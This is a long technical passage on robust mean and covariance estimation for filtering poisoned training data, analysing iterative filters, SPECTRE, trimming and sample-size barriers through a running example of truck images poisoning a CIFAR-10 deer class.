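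Lai, Rao and Vempala used the same fact differently. Their method gives distant examples less weight and then uses the weighted covariance to split the space into two halves. In the half with the smaller variances, outliers can't have moved the mean far, so the method accepts the weighted mean there. It then repeats this on the other half until one or two dimensions remain, where a median works well.

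### The iterative filter

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps all the dimensions and removes outliers until λ is small. In the version in *Lecture 5* (2025), every example starts with weight 1/n, and the algorithm then runs in rounds:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance, and find the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue λ.
2. If λ is below a fixed threshold, stop and return the weighted mean.
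3. Otherwise give each example the score τᵢ = (vᵀ(xᵢ − μ(w)))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
4. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score of any example that still has weight, and go back to step 1.

The highest-scoring example ends the round with weight zero, and examples near the centre lose almost no weight. The original version instead looks for a distance T along v beyond which there are more examples than the tail of the clean distribution allows, and deletes every example beyond T. The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues amounts to a single round of this procedure with a fixed number of deletions.

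In the example with 5% of the group at (1, 1, …, 1), the top eigenvector points toward the cluster. The group's mean is 3.2 from the clean centre and 60.8 from the poisons, so each poison scores about 3,700, while the clean examples average about 11. Because all the poisons share the highest score, they lose all their weight in one round. The clean examples lose 0.3% of theirs on average. With enough data, λ is then close to 1 and the filter stops.

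For less obvious poisons, we need to prove that the filter doesn't remove too much clean data. The weight that a set of examples loses in a round is the sum of wᵢτᵢ over the set, divided by τ_max. Over all examples, the sum of wᵢτᵢ is λ, so the poisons lose more weight than the clean examples whenever they contribute more than λ/2. The clean examples contribute at most their variance along v plus the squared distance between the clean mean and the current weighted mean. The inequality above bounds that squared distance by roughly 2ελ plus smaller terms. The clean contribution therefore grows much more slowly than λ and stays below λ/2 as long as λ is above the threshold.

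Each round before the filter stops therefore removes more weight from the poisons than from the clean examples. The poisons start with only a share ε of the weight, so the clean examples lose less than ε in total, and the inequality still holds in the next round. When the filter stops, λ is below a constant, and the error of the mean is of order √ε.

The constants are tolerable at low poison rates. *Lecture 5* assumes that the clean variance is at most 2 in every direction and sets the threshold at 11, which is just high enough at ε = 0.05. The lecture allows ε up to 0.1 with the same threshold, but its inequality requires a threshold of about 75 at ε = 0.1. The lecture's argument fails at ε ≈ 0.134. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) proves that several reweighting methods work as long as the share they trim, which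 has to be slightly more than ε, stays below 1/3. The largest truck attack has ε = 0.091.

Each round reduces at least one example's weight to zero, so the filter needs at most 2εn + 1 rounds, or 1,001 for 500 trucks in a group of 5,500. *Lecture 14* (2025) shows how an attacker can make it slow by placing outliers on both sides of the centre along each of the d axes, further out on each successive axis. The outliers cancel, so the mean is right from the start, but the filter still removes the outliers one axis per round. A later section describes scores that avoid this delay by measuring many directions at once.

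### A lower threshold for Gaussian data

A threshold of 11 is wasteful if the clean variance is exactly 1 in every direction. Counting the clean variance as well, the bound for an attacker who only adds points becomes

$$\|s\|^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\big(\lambda-(1-\varepsilon)\big).$$

At ε = 0.05, λ = 11 permits a shift of 0.73, while λ = 1.45 permits only 0.16.

The filter as described doesn't work with such a low threshold. When λ is close to 1, the clean examples account for most of the total score, and step 4 would take more weight from them than from the poisons. *Lecture 7* (2025) therefore reweights only the highest-scoring examples, which together make up 2ε of the weight.

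This works because Gaussian data have few examples far from the mean. Along any fixed direction, the furthest 5% of a standard Gaussian have an average squared distance of 5.6 from the mean. If the user knows only that the variance is 1, that average could be as high as 20. *Lecture 6* (2025) proves that with about d/ε² samples the Gaussian behaviour holds for all directions and all small subsets at once, with an average squared distance of order log(1/ε). Poisons that shift the mean by much more than ε√log(1/ε) must then outscore the clean examples in the top 2ε, so the filter can safely continue until λ exceeds 1 by only a constant times ε log(1/ε).

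### How accurate the estimates can be

The table lists the part of the error that the poisons cause. The numbers in the last column are calculated with every unknown constant set to 1, so they show only relative size. "Sub-Gaussian" means the tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

| Clean data | Estimator | Error from poisons | At ε = 0.05, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, covariance I | Coordinate-wise or geometric median | ε√d | 3.2 |
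| Variance at most 1 in every direction | Filter | √ε | 0.22 |
| Gaussian, covariance I | Lai, Rao and Vempala | ε√log d | 0.14 |
| Sub-Gaussian, covariance I | Filter using the tail | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Gaussian, covariance I | Tukey median (exponential time) | ε | 0.05 |

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) proves both filter bounds for a fast variant of the algorithm, with an added sampling error of order √(d/n). No estimator can avoid this error, because even the mean of n clean Gaussian examples differs from the true mean by about √(d/n).

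The bound of √ε is the best possible when the user knows only that the variance is at most 1. If a share ε of the examples lies at distance 1/√ε, it adds a variance of about 1 and moves the mean by √ε, and nobody can tell whether those examples are poisons or part of the clean distribution. Stronger assumptions rule out such a group. Oliveira and colleagues show that if the p-th moments are bounded, the error can fall to ε^(1−1/p), which is 0.11 for p = 4 at ε = 0.05. For sub-Gaussian data, Dong and colleagues report that efficient algorithms are widely believed to be unable to do better than ε√log(1/ε), a belief supported by lower bounds for one broad class of algorithms.

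In the running example, the sampling term is the larger problem. With 5,000 clean deer and all 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.91, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1.6 million deer. The sampling error harms a poison filter less than 0.91 suggests, because it is spread over all directions and is only 0.014 along any one direction fixed in advance. The shift that poisons cause may also do little harm. At ε = 0.05, poisons six standard deviations out move the ordinary mean by 0.3 standard deviations, so they still lie 5.7 from it.

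The covariance matters more. All the bounds below √ε require that the user knows the covariance or that the variance is the same in every direction. With a general unknown covariance, filtering and reweighting methods achieve only an error of order √ε times the largest clean standard deviation, according to Oliveira and colleagues. Lower bounds suggest that efficient methods can't improve on this with far fewer than d² examples, even if the higher moments are bounded.

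### When examples are scarce

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reported the filter's first thorough tests, which used plenty of data. They drew 10d/ε² samples with ε = 0.1, or 100,000 samples for 100 dimensions and 400,000 for 400. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean samples alone, while the errors of the geometric median and of simple pruning grew with the dimension. The filter needed tuning to achieve this, because a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The researchers centred the projected data on their median and adjusted the cutoff until the filter discarded a fraction between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points.

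A class of CIFAR-10 has about as many examples as features. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested mean estimators under this condition, usually with 500 dimensions, 500 examples and 10% corruption. They compared the ordinary mean with coordinate-wise and geometric medians, a trimmed mean, the median of means (which takes the median of the averages of chunks of the data), the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and the eigenvalue filter. They also tested a filter with entropy scores, which combine many directions, and two methods that optimise the weights directly, one by gradient descent and one by semidefinite programming.

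The published filters failed badly, and the cause was the stopping threshold. The code stopped when λ fell below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. That is reasonable if the clean covariance computed from the sample is close to I. But with n Gaussian examples in d dimensions, the top eigenvalue of even a clean sample is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n = d. The filter found an excess that no deletion could cure and went on until hardly any data remained. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

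$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}+t/\sqrt{n}\right)^2, \qquad t=10,$$

which is 6.0 at n = d = 500. The table gives their average errors over five runs on Gaussian data with known covariance I.

| Estimator | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 | Seconds, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
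| Eigenvalue filter, old threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalue filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Entropy filter, old threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Entropy filter, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Semidefinite program, new threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

The mean of the clean examples alone would be off by about √(500/450) = 1.05 in the larger sample and √(500/180) = 1.67 in the smaller one, so the corruption adds almost no error to the corrected filters' estimates. With the old threshold, the entropy filter's error of about 21 is close to the 22.4 expected from using a single random example as the estimate.

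A user who runs the old code on the "deer" group would have the same problem. For ε = 1/11 the old threshold is 1.65, but 5,500 clean examples with 4,096 features would have a top eigenvalue of about 3.5. The user would have to reduce the features to fewer than about 450 dimensions for clean data to pass.

A higher threshold also lets more poison through. At n = d = 500 and ε = 0.1, a top eigenvalue of 6 is compatible with a shift of up to 0.8 in the mean. That is tolerable for estimating the mean, because the sampling error is larger. But a shift of 0.8 corresponds to poisoned examples about eight standard deviations from the clean mean, and the filter may remove none of them.

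The ranking held across several kinds of corruption. When Anderson and Phillips put a tight cluster of outliers at distance √d, the corrected filters and gradient descent nearly matched the mean of the clean examples, while the coordinate-wise and geometric medians did considerably worse even with plenty of data. When the adversary only deleted extreme clean points, no method beat the ordinary mean, but this case doesn't apply to the truck attacker, who doesn't delete any deer. The methods that take a corruption rate as input still worked fairly well with a wrong value, as long as it wasn't below the true rate.

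Changing the clean distribution had more effect. With heavy-tailed clean data, the filters beat even the mean of the clean examples. When the clean data came from three separate Gaussian clusters, the eigenvalue filter got much worse at higher corruption rates, and Anderson and Phillips suspect it was deleting a whole clean cluster. A class of photographs may well have such subgroups. On features from real language and image models, the eigenvalue filter often did worse than the ordinary mean.

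In most of these synthetic tests, the filter used the true covariance. When it was unknown, Anderson and Phillips rescaled all the features by a single number, computed from the total variance of the corrupted sample. They rejected a robust estimate of that number because it was often too low. When the estimate is too low, clean examples look too spread out to pass the threshold, and the filter keeps deleting them.

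## Estimating the covariance of the clean examples

For data with mean zero, Σ is the average of the matrices xxᵀ, whose entries are products of two features. With k features, each matrix has k² entries, which can be written as a single vector. The user needs the mean of these vectors over the deer alone, but some of the vectors come from trucks.

### Pairing examples to remove the mean

The deer don't have mean zero, and the user doesn't yet know their mean. Hayase and colleagues get round this by splitting the group into two halves, subtracting each example in one half from a partner in the other, and dividing the difference by √2. For two deer, the means cancel and the variances add, so the result has mean zero and covariance Σ. (Their printed pseudocode subtracts the same example from all the others, which must be a slip.)

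Pairing halves the number of vectors and nearly doubles the contaminated share, because a single truck contaminates a pair. With 500 trucks among 5,500 examples and random pairing, about 17% of the pairs contain a truck. Nearly all of these pair one truck with one deer, so their differences centre on Δ/√2 or −Δ/√2. The trucks' mean shift still adds ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, the same amount as before pairing.

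### Why the filter needs fourth moments

The mean filter compares the variance of the data with the variance that clean data should have. Here the data are products of two features, so their variance depends on averages of products of four, called fourth moments. For a single feature x with mean zero and variance σ², the variance of x² is the average of x⁴ minus σ⁴. This is 3σ⁴ − σ⁴ = 2σ⁴ for a Gaussian, 5σ⁴ for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, and zero for a feature that is always +σ or −σ. The user therefore can't determine from σ² alone how much variation in x² is suspicious.

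Assuming that the clean data are Gaussian fills the gap. For any symmetric matrix A,

$$\operatorname{Var}(x^{\top}Ax) = 2\,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}A\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. But the formula contains Σ, the very matrix the user is trying to estimate.

Diakonikolas and Kane explain that an upper bound on Σ is enough to run a filter, because it gives an upper bound on the variance of xxᵀ. Twice the covariance of the whole sample works as a first bound, since poisons can add a lot of variance but can't take much away. Filtering with this bound gives a better estimate of Σ, which gives a tighter bound for the next round. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 1, the first bound is 10, and each round leaves an error of up to a fifth of the current bound. The bound then falls to 3, 1.6 and 1.32, and settles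 at 1.25. The algorithm has to alternate between whitening and filtering because each step uses the other's latest result.

### The procedure SPECTRE uses

SPECTRE takes its covariance filter from the version that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017. It works on the paired differences:

1. Compute Σ′, the average of xxᵀ over the remaining vectors. If any vector has xᵀΣ′⁻¹x above a constant times k log n, delete it and start again.
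2. Whiten the vectors with the current estimate, y = Σ′^(−1/2)x.
3. Among all symmetric matrices A with Frobenius norm 1, find the one for which yᵀAy varies most. For Gaussian data the variance is 2 whichever A one picks.
4. If the largest variance is at most 2(1 + Cε log²(1/ε)), where C is a constant, stop and return Σ′.
5. Otherwise give each vector the score p = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2, where tr A is the sum of A's diagonal entries. Centre the scores on their median, find a cutoff beyond which there are more vectors than the tail of the clean distribution allows, delete those vectors and go back to step 1.

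In the two-feature case from earlier, the clean variances are 100 and 1, the poisons lie 6 units out along the narrow axis, and ε = 0.05. The first round whitens with the group's own covariance, which masks the poisons, but they are still detectable in the fourth moments. About 9.5% of the pairs contain exactly one poison, and these pairs lie around 4.2 units out on either side. After whitening, the square of the narrow feature has a variance of 5.0, compared with 2 for Gaussian data, so step 3 picks the narrow axis.

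A cutoff at p = 2 then deletes about 85% of the mixed pairs and 0.1% of the others. The estimated variance on the narrow axis drops from 2.71 to 1.09 in one round. Poisoned examples whose true distance is 6 standard deviations now measure 5.7, compared with 3.6 under ordinary whitening.

With the cutoff in the published proof, the filter would have deleted none of the mixed pairs. That cutoff is at least 10 log(1/ε), which is 23 even when ε is the 10% corruption rate of the pairs. Masking keeps the typical score of a mixed pair below about 7, however far out the attacker puts a tight cluster. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the cutoff for both the mean and the covariance, and found tuning especially important for the covariance.

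Step 3 also looks expensive. It asks for the top eigenvector of a matrix with k² rows and k² columns, which has 100 million entries when k is 100. Hayase and colleagues never build that matrix. They only multiply it by candidate matrices A, using

$$A \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(y_i^{\top}A\,y_i\big)\,y_iy_i^{\top} \;-\; \operatorname{tr}(A)\,I,$$

where n here counts the paired vectors, and a small number of such products is enough to find the best A. This made their code several orders of magnitude faster.

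Once the filter returns an estimate Σ̂, the user whitens the original, unpaired examples with it. The clean examples then have a covariance close to I, so the iterative mean filter can use its low Gaussian threshold. Multiplying the estimated mean by Σ̂^(1/2) converts it back to the original units. The error in the mean is of order ε√log(1/ε) clean standard deviations. An error of 0.09 standard deviations would be 0.9 units on the wide axis and 0.09 on the narrow one.

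In *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) reach the same accuracy for Gaussian data without first publishing a covariance estimate. They avoid publishing one to protect the privacy of the people in the data. This doesn't help with filtering poisoned data, which requires the covariance anyway.

### Relative error is what whitening needs

If the clean data are Gaussian and there are enough of them, the estimate satisfies, with probability at least 9/10,

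$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} - I\big\|_F = O\big(\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

The bound doesn't grow with the number of features. It comes from the same trade-off as the bound for the mean. To shift an average by s, a share ε of corrupted vectors must add about s²/ε to the variance. The filter stops when the excess variance is of order ε log²(1/ε), so s is at most of order ε log(1/ε). A much lower threshold would risk rejecting clean data, because quadratic scores have longer tails than the features themselves. In their 2016 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues could guarantee the stability of Gaussian fourth moments only to within order ε log²(1/ε) when a share ε of the examples is removed.

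The matrix inside the norm compares Σ̂ with Σ after whitening by the true covariance. If its norm is at most δ, then in every direction u

$$(1-\delta)\,u^{\top}\Sigma u \;\le\; u^{\top}\hat\Sigma u \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,u^{\top}\Sigma u .$$

The error in each estimated variance is therefore at most a fraction δ of the true variance, however small that variance is. If the unknown constant is set to 1, δ is 0.15 at ε = 0.05, and a true separation of 6 standard deviations would be measured as between 5.6 and 6.5.

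A bound on the plain difference Σ̂ − Σ is much weaker. If an estimator guarantees only that no variance is off by more than 5 units, the error in the two-feature case can be 5% of the largest variance but five times the smallest.

| Estimated variances (true values 100 and 1) | Clean variance after whitening | Measured distance of poisons 6 units out on the narrow axis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 6.0 |
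| 105 and 1.05 (5% relative error) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 5.9 |
| 105 and 6 (absolute error of 5) | 0.95 and 0.17 | 2.4 |
| 100 and 0.1 (absolute error of 0.9) | 1 and 10 | 19 |

If the estimated variance along the narrow axis is too high, the poisons become harder to distinguish from the clean examples. An estimate that is too low looks better in the table, but it makes the clean deer look more unusual as well as the trucks. If the poisons were in some other direction, the filter would then delete clean deer that lie far out along the narrow axis. Small errors in the directions of the axes also do damage. An estimate with the right two variances but its long axis tilted by six degrees gives a variance of 2.1 along the true narrow axis, about twice the correct value.

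The covariance method of Lai, Rao and Vempala has the weaker kind of guarantee, which depends on how the features are scaled. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it with 5% noise and up to 100 features, and its relative error was 0.1 to 2 higher than that of the clean sample's covariance. The relative error of their own filter was about 0.0001 higher in high dimension.

### Trimming and the minimum covariance determinant

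An alternative is trimming, which computes the covariance of all the examples, removes those with the largest Mahalanobis distances, and recomputes the covariance from the rest. Trimming assumes that poisoned examples have larger distances than clean ones. Masking alone can make that assumption false, because poisoned examples can inflate the initial covariance estimate and so reduce their own distances.

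Poisoned points at the centre of the data can also distort the covariance estimate. In one of the 2017 tests, the clean covariance was the identity and all the noise was at the centre. Such points make up 5% of the data and shrink every variance by 5%, which gives a Frobenius error of 0.5 over 100 features. Trimming by distance keeps them all because it removes the points farthest from the centre. The quadratic test can find them. With 100 features, the squared length of a clean example averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so a squared length of zero is seven standard deviations below the mean.

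The minimum covariance determinant, a more careful method that Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, searches for the h examples out of n whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the variances along the principal axes, so the method picks the most compact subset of a given size, usually between half and three quarters of the data. It assumes that at least h examples are clean, that they form a single roughly elliptical cloud, and that h is well above k. With all 4,096 features and h = 2,750, every subset has determinant zero, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them.

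Checking all subsets is infeasible, so practical versions start from many small random subsets and improve each one. Each starting subset needs k + 1 examples. When one example in eleven is a truck and k is 100, only about one starting subset in 15,000 contains no trucks. A subset with trucks may still lead to the right answer, but this isn't guaranteed. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a random-subset version of the minimum volume ellipsoid, a closely related method, and found that its error grew with the dimension, as did the error of simple pruning.

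Even a perfect search can choose a subset that contains poisons, because including many identical points can lower the determinant. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisons at a single point and h is 95% of n. Replacing an equal number of clean examples with the poisons multiplies the determinant by at most (18/19)ᵏ(1 + ρ²/19). For k = 100 this is below 1 until ρ reaches about 65, so the poisoned subset has the smaller determinant even when the poisons are 60 standard deviations away. Real poisons are more spread out than this, and including them raises the determinant if they vary as much as the deer, but the weakness still gets worse with every added feature.

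### Clean data that are not Gaussian

The filter's benchmark of 2 is right only if the fourth moments of the clean data match those of a Gaussian. Suppose instead that a clean feature follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Differences between pairs of examples then follow a Laplace distribution, and their whitened squares have a variance of 5. The poisoned axis above had the same variance, so the filter would start deleting the clean tail.

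Small clean subgroups cause a similar problem. The top two principal components of genetic data from 1,387 Europeans resemble a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added noise to this data. Their filter removed most of the noise and recovered the map, but it also removed some real people, mainly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data.

Diakonikolas and Kane note that the same approach gives a weaker guarantee, with error of order √ε, for the wider class of distributions whose fourth moments are suitably bounded in terms of their covariance. At ε = 0.05, √ε is 0.22 and ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, so the increase in error may be modest at the contamination rates that matter here.

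Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, recovers the Gaussian rate for elliptical distributions. These have the form x = μ + ξAU, where U is a random point on the unit sphere, A is a fixed matrix, and ξ is a random positive number that scales the example's distance from μ. The family includes the multivariate Laplace and Student's t distributions, some of which have no finite variance. Novikov pairs the examples as before and rescales the difference within each pair to the same length. This cancels ξ, so the result depends only on the shape matrix AAᵀ, which is proportional to the covariance when the covariance exists. The unknown scale factor doesn't change a ranking by Mahalanobis distance.

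The fourth moments of the rescaled vectors still depend on the unknown shape, but this dependence weakens as the shape approaches a sphere. So the algorithm works in three stages, each on fresh examples. It first whitens with a rough estimate, then filters using only the variances along single directions, and finally filters using all quadratic scores.

Novikov's theorem also needs the poison rate to be high enough for the dimension. The error in any single direction, which matters for whitening, is of order ε log(1/ε) only if ε is at least a constant times log(d)/d. For the Frobenius norm, ε must be at least a constant times log(d)/√d. With 100 features and the constant set to 1, the minimum poison rates are 4.6% and 46%, and the real constant is larger. The total variance must also be at least a multiple of log d times the largest variance in any direction, which rules out data dominated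 by a few directions. Data with an exponential tail on only one feature isn't elliptical either, because ξ stretches all directions together. The result is a theoretical advance, but it seems unlikely to help a filter that works with a few dozen features.

According to Novikov, a 2024 result showed that polynomial-time algorithms can estimate the covariance of sub-Gaussian data with an error in every direction that doesn't depend on the dimension d. Getting close to an error of ε this way requires a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial in d.

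Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, trade accuracy for speed and a much smaller sample. Their method looks for examples that have large inner products with one another after whitening. Poisons that distort one direction have inner products of order 1/ε, compared with around √d for clean examples. The test therefore works only when the poison rate ε is well below 1/√d, and Duchi and colleagues write that above this level their estimator "fails catastrophically". At the truck attack's rate of 1/11, the data must have far fewer than 121 features. Below the limit on sub-Gaussian data, and at still lower poison rates on some heavy-tailed data, the method guarantees a relative error of at most 1/2. Poisons 6 standard deviations from the mean would then be at least 4.9 standard deviations away when measured with the estimated covariance.

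## How many examples per class the covariance estimate needs

The error bounds for the covariance filter hold only if there are enough examples. Whether the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class are enough depends on how accurate the estimate has to be and how much computing time the user has.

### What clean data alone require

Chance alone inflates the largest variance of a clean sample, as the tests of mean estimators showed, and also shrinks the smallest. For Gaussian features with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$.

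| Features | Estimated variances, 5,000 examples | Estimated variances, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.64 to 1.44 |
| 50 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 0.31 to 2.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 to 3.6 | 0 to 15 |

With all 4,096 features and 5,000 examples, the smallest variance estimate is about a hundredth of the true variance, so the covariance estimate would be unusable even without poisoning. The range of the variance estimates depends only on d/n, the ratio of features to examples, so keeping that range fixed requires n to grow in proportion to d.

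A multiple of d examples is also enough when some are poisoned, if computing time doesn't matter. Hayase and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm that needs only this many examples but takes exponential time, and a proof that no method can work with fewer.

The theorem behind SPECTRE requires about d²/ε² examples. Part of the difference comes from its use of the Frobenius norm, which counts the errors in all d² entries of the covariance matrix. For clean, whitened Gaussian data, the squared error averages d(d+1)/n. With 50 features and 5,000 examples, the Frobenius error is therefore about 0.71, although no single variance is off by much more than a fifth. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about a million examples, even without poison. Whitening only requires the variance in each direction to be roughly right, so a weaker guarantee is enough, such as every estimated variance being within 10% of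 its true value.

### Why fast algorithms need about d² examples

At a fixed poison rate, the known fast algorithms need about d² examples even for the weaker guarantee, because the covariance filter depends on fourth moments. It looks for a quadratic score whose variance exceeds 2, the value for Gaussian data. With k features there are k(k+1)/2 distinct products of two features, and 5,000 clean deer give only 2,500 paired differences. If the formula above roughly holds for products too, the largest variance in a clean sample is about 3.3 for 20 features, 5.9 for 50 and 11.7 for 100. If the filter's unknown constant is 1, its stopping threshold at ε = 0.05 is 2.9, so clean data would fail the test at all three sizes and only the filter's check on the tails would protect the clean examples. The excess variance disappears once the pairs far outnumber the products, which takes a multiple of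 k² examples.

An attacker can place poisons so that no moment below the fourth reveals them. Suppose the clean data has mean 0, with variance 0.5 along some hidden direction v and 1 in every other direction. Poisons make up 5% of the group, half at +3.24 along v and half at −3.24. The group's mean is then 0, its variance along v is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1, and its third moment is 0, all as in a standard Gaussian. The poisons lie 4.6 clean standard deviations from the mean, but the lowest moment that differs from a standard Gaussian's is the fourth, which is 6.2 instead of 3.

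*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem of finding one non-Gaussian direction in d dimensions. Searching a fine grid of directions needs only a multiple of d examples but takes exponential time. The standard fast methods need about d^(m/2) examples, where the m-th moment is the first that differs from a Gaussian's. For the attacker above, that is d². A single cluster of trucks would also leave a nonzero third moment, which lowers this to d^1.5, or about 262,000 examples for 4,096 features. SPECTRE can't use the third moment, because it subtracts examples in pairs, which makes the data symmetric.

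### How strong the evidence for a barrier is

Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm must use d² examples. Researchers have instead proved limits for three broad families of algorithms.

A statistical-query algorithm queries the average of a bounded function over the distribution, rather than individual examples, and receives an answer correct to within a stated tolerance. Many filters can be recast this way because means and variances are averages. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) explains that a lower bound in this model means any such algorithm must make either a very large number of queries or at least one query with a very small tolerance, which takes many examples to answer. For robust covariance estimation at a constant poison rate, Hayase and colleagues take the statistical-query bound as a sign that a polynomial-time algorithm using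 d^1.99 examples is unlikely.

Low-degree bounds concern polynomials in the data. If no low-degree polynomial takes clearly different values on poisoned and clean data sets, researchers take this as evidence that no fast algorithm can tell them apart. The other two models don't fully cover the third family, the sum-of-squares hierarchy, which consists of increasingly large convex optimisation problems. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved that algorithms in this hierarchy also fail to estimate the covariance to within constant relative error with noticeably fewer than d² examples.

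All three results describe growth as d becomes large, and none gives a number for d = 4,096. They also have known exceptions. If the distribution along the hidden direction takes only a few exact values, algorithms based on integer lattices can find that direction using a number of examples proportional to d, though they fail with even a little noise.

Two results from 2026 weaken the low-degree evidence further. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) describes a natural problem that the method wrongly predicts is hard. A small share of the points lies on a line or at a single spot, and a simple algorithm finds them by checking whether a few points are nearly linearly dependent. Unlike the lattice methods, this algorithm tolerates noise. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved a standard form of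 the general conjecture with a specially constructed graph problem. Neither result gives a better covariance estimator, and Jia and Vijayaraghavan note that researchers still believe the hidden-direction problem is hard. The agreement of three models makes a barrier plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

### Rare poisons need fewer examples

The d² barrier applies when the poison rate is a fixed constant. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, showed that the cost falls with the square of the rate. For Gaussian data under strong contamination, their algorithm estimates every variance to within about 10% from roughly

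$$\varepsilon^2 d^{\,2+2\gamma} + d^{\,1+\gamma}$$

examples, for any γ > 0 the user picks. Earlier fast algorithms needed about εd². The low-degree bound is about ε²d² + d, so little room for improvement remains if that bound reflects a real barrier.

With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, and ε²d² is about 42,000 at ε = 0.05. The table gives the totals for the truck attacks, ignoring γ and all constants.

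| Poisoned trucks | Poison rate | Earlier algorithms, εd² + d | 2024 algorithm, ε²d² + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 1.53 million | 143,000 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 803,000 | 42,000 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 413,000 | 14,000 |

When the poisoning rate is below 1/√d, or about 79 trucks among 5,000 deer, handling the poisons requires no more examples than the clean data already do. But even the smallest total in the table is nearly three times the number of examples in the class.

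To get these rates, an algorithm has to certify that no small group of clean examples accounts for much of the variance in any direction. A small group that does is then suspect. For a group S with a share ε of the examples, the earlier proof used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(v^{\top}x_i)^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v^{\top}x_i)^4}.$$

A computer can certify that the average fourth power is at most of order 1 + d²/n. The resulting bound is small only if n is well above εd². With 5,000 examples and 4,096 features, the bound is about 13, which is useless when the total variance in each direction is 1. The new proof uses products of inner products around a cycle of examples, such as $(x_1^{\top}x_2)(x_2^{\top}x_3)(x_3^{\top}x_1)$. It splits the sum of these products into many parts and bounds each part using the eigenvalues of a separate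 matrix.

The ignored factors matter in practice. The running time is n raised to a power of order 1/γ. At γ = 0.1, that power is a constant times 10, and the poison term still grows by a factor of d^0.2, or about 5. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but its algorithm is too slow to run on a class such as deer.

This was still the best known trade-off in May 2026, when Adil, Błasiok and colleagues published *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, and no faster covariance estimator seems to have appeared since. A common first step in robust regression is to whiten the data with a robust covariance. Fast regression methods that skip this step need only a multiple of d examples, but their error grows with the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest clean variance to the smallest. When methods that skip whitening are used to estimate a mean, their error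 in clean standard deviations is of order √(εκ). In the earlier two-feature case, κ is 100, so at ε = 0.05 the error could be about 2.2 standard deviations.

*On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) extends fast algorithms to clean data from log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and the Laplace. Reaching an error of order √ε takes a number of examples polynomial in d, and reducing the error to about ε log²(1/ε) takes more than polynomially many.

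### Projecting onto k principal components

SPECTRE avoids the problem by estimating a much smaller matrix. It subtracts the group's mean, finds the top k principal components of the whole group, including the poisons, and keeps only each example's coordinates along them. The robust estimate, the whitening and the scoring take place in these k dimensions.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem that Hayase and colleagues cite requires k²/ε² examples. With k = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is 1 million, whereas k² is 2,500 and ε²k² + k is about 56, both smaller than the class size of 5,000. With 5,000 examples, the theorem would justify only three dimensions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover SPECTRE as people would use it, and the support for a larger k comes from experiments.

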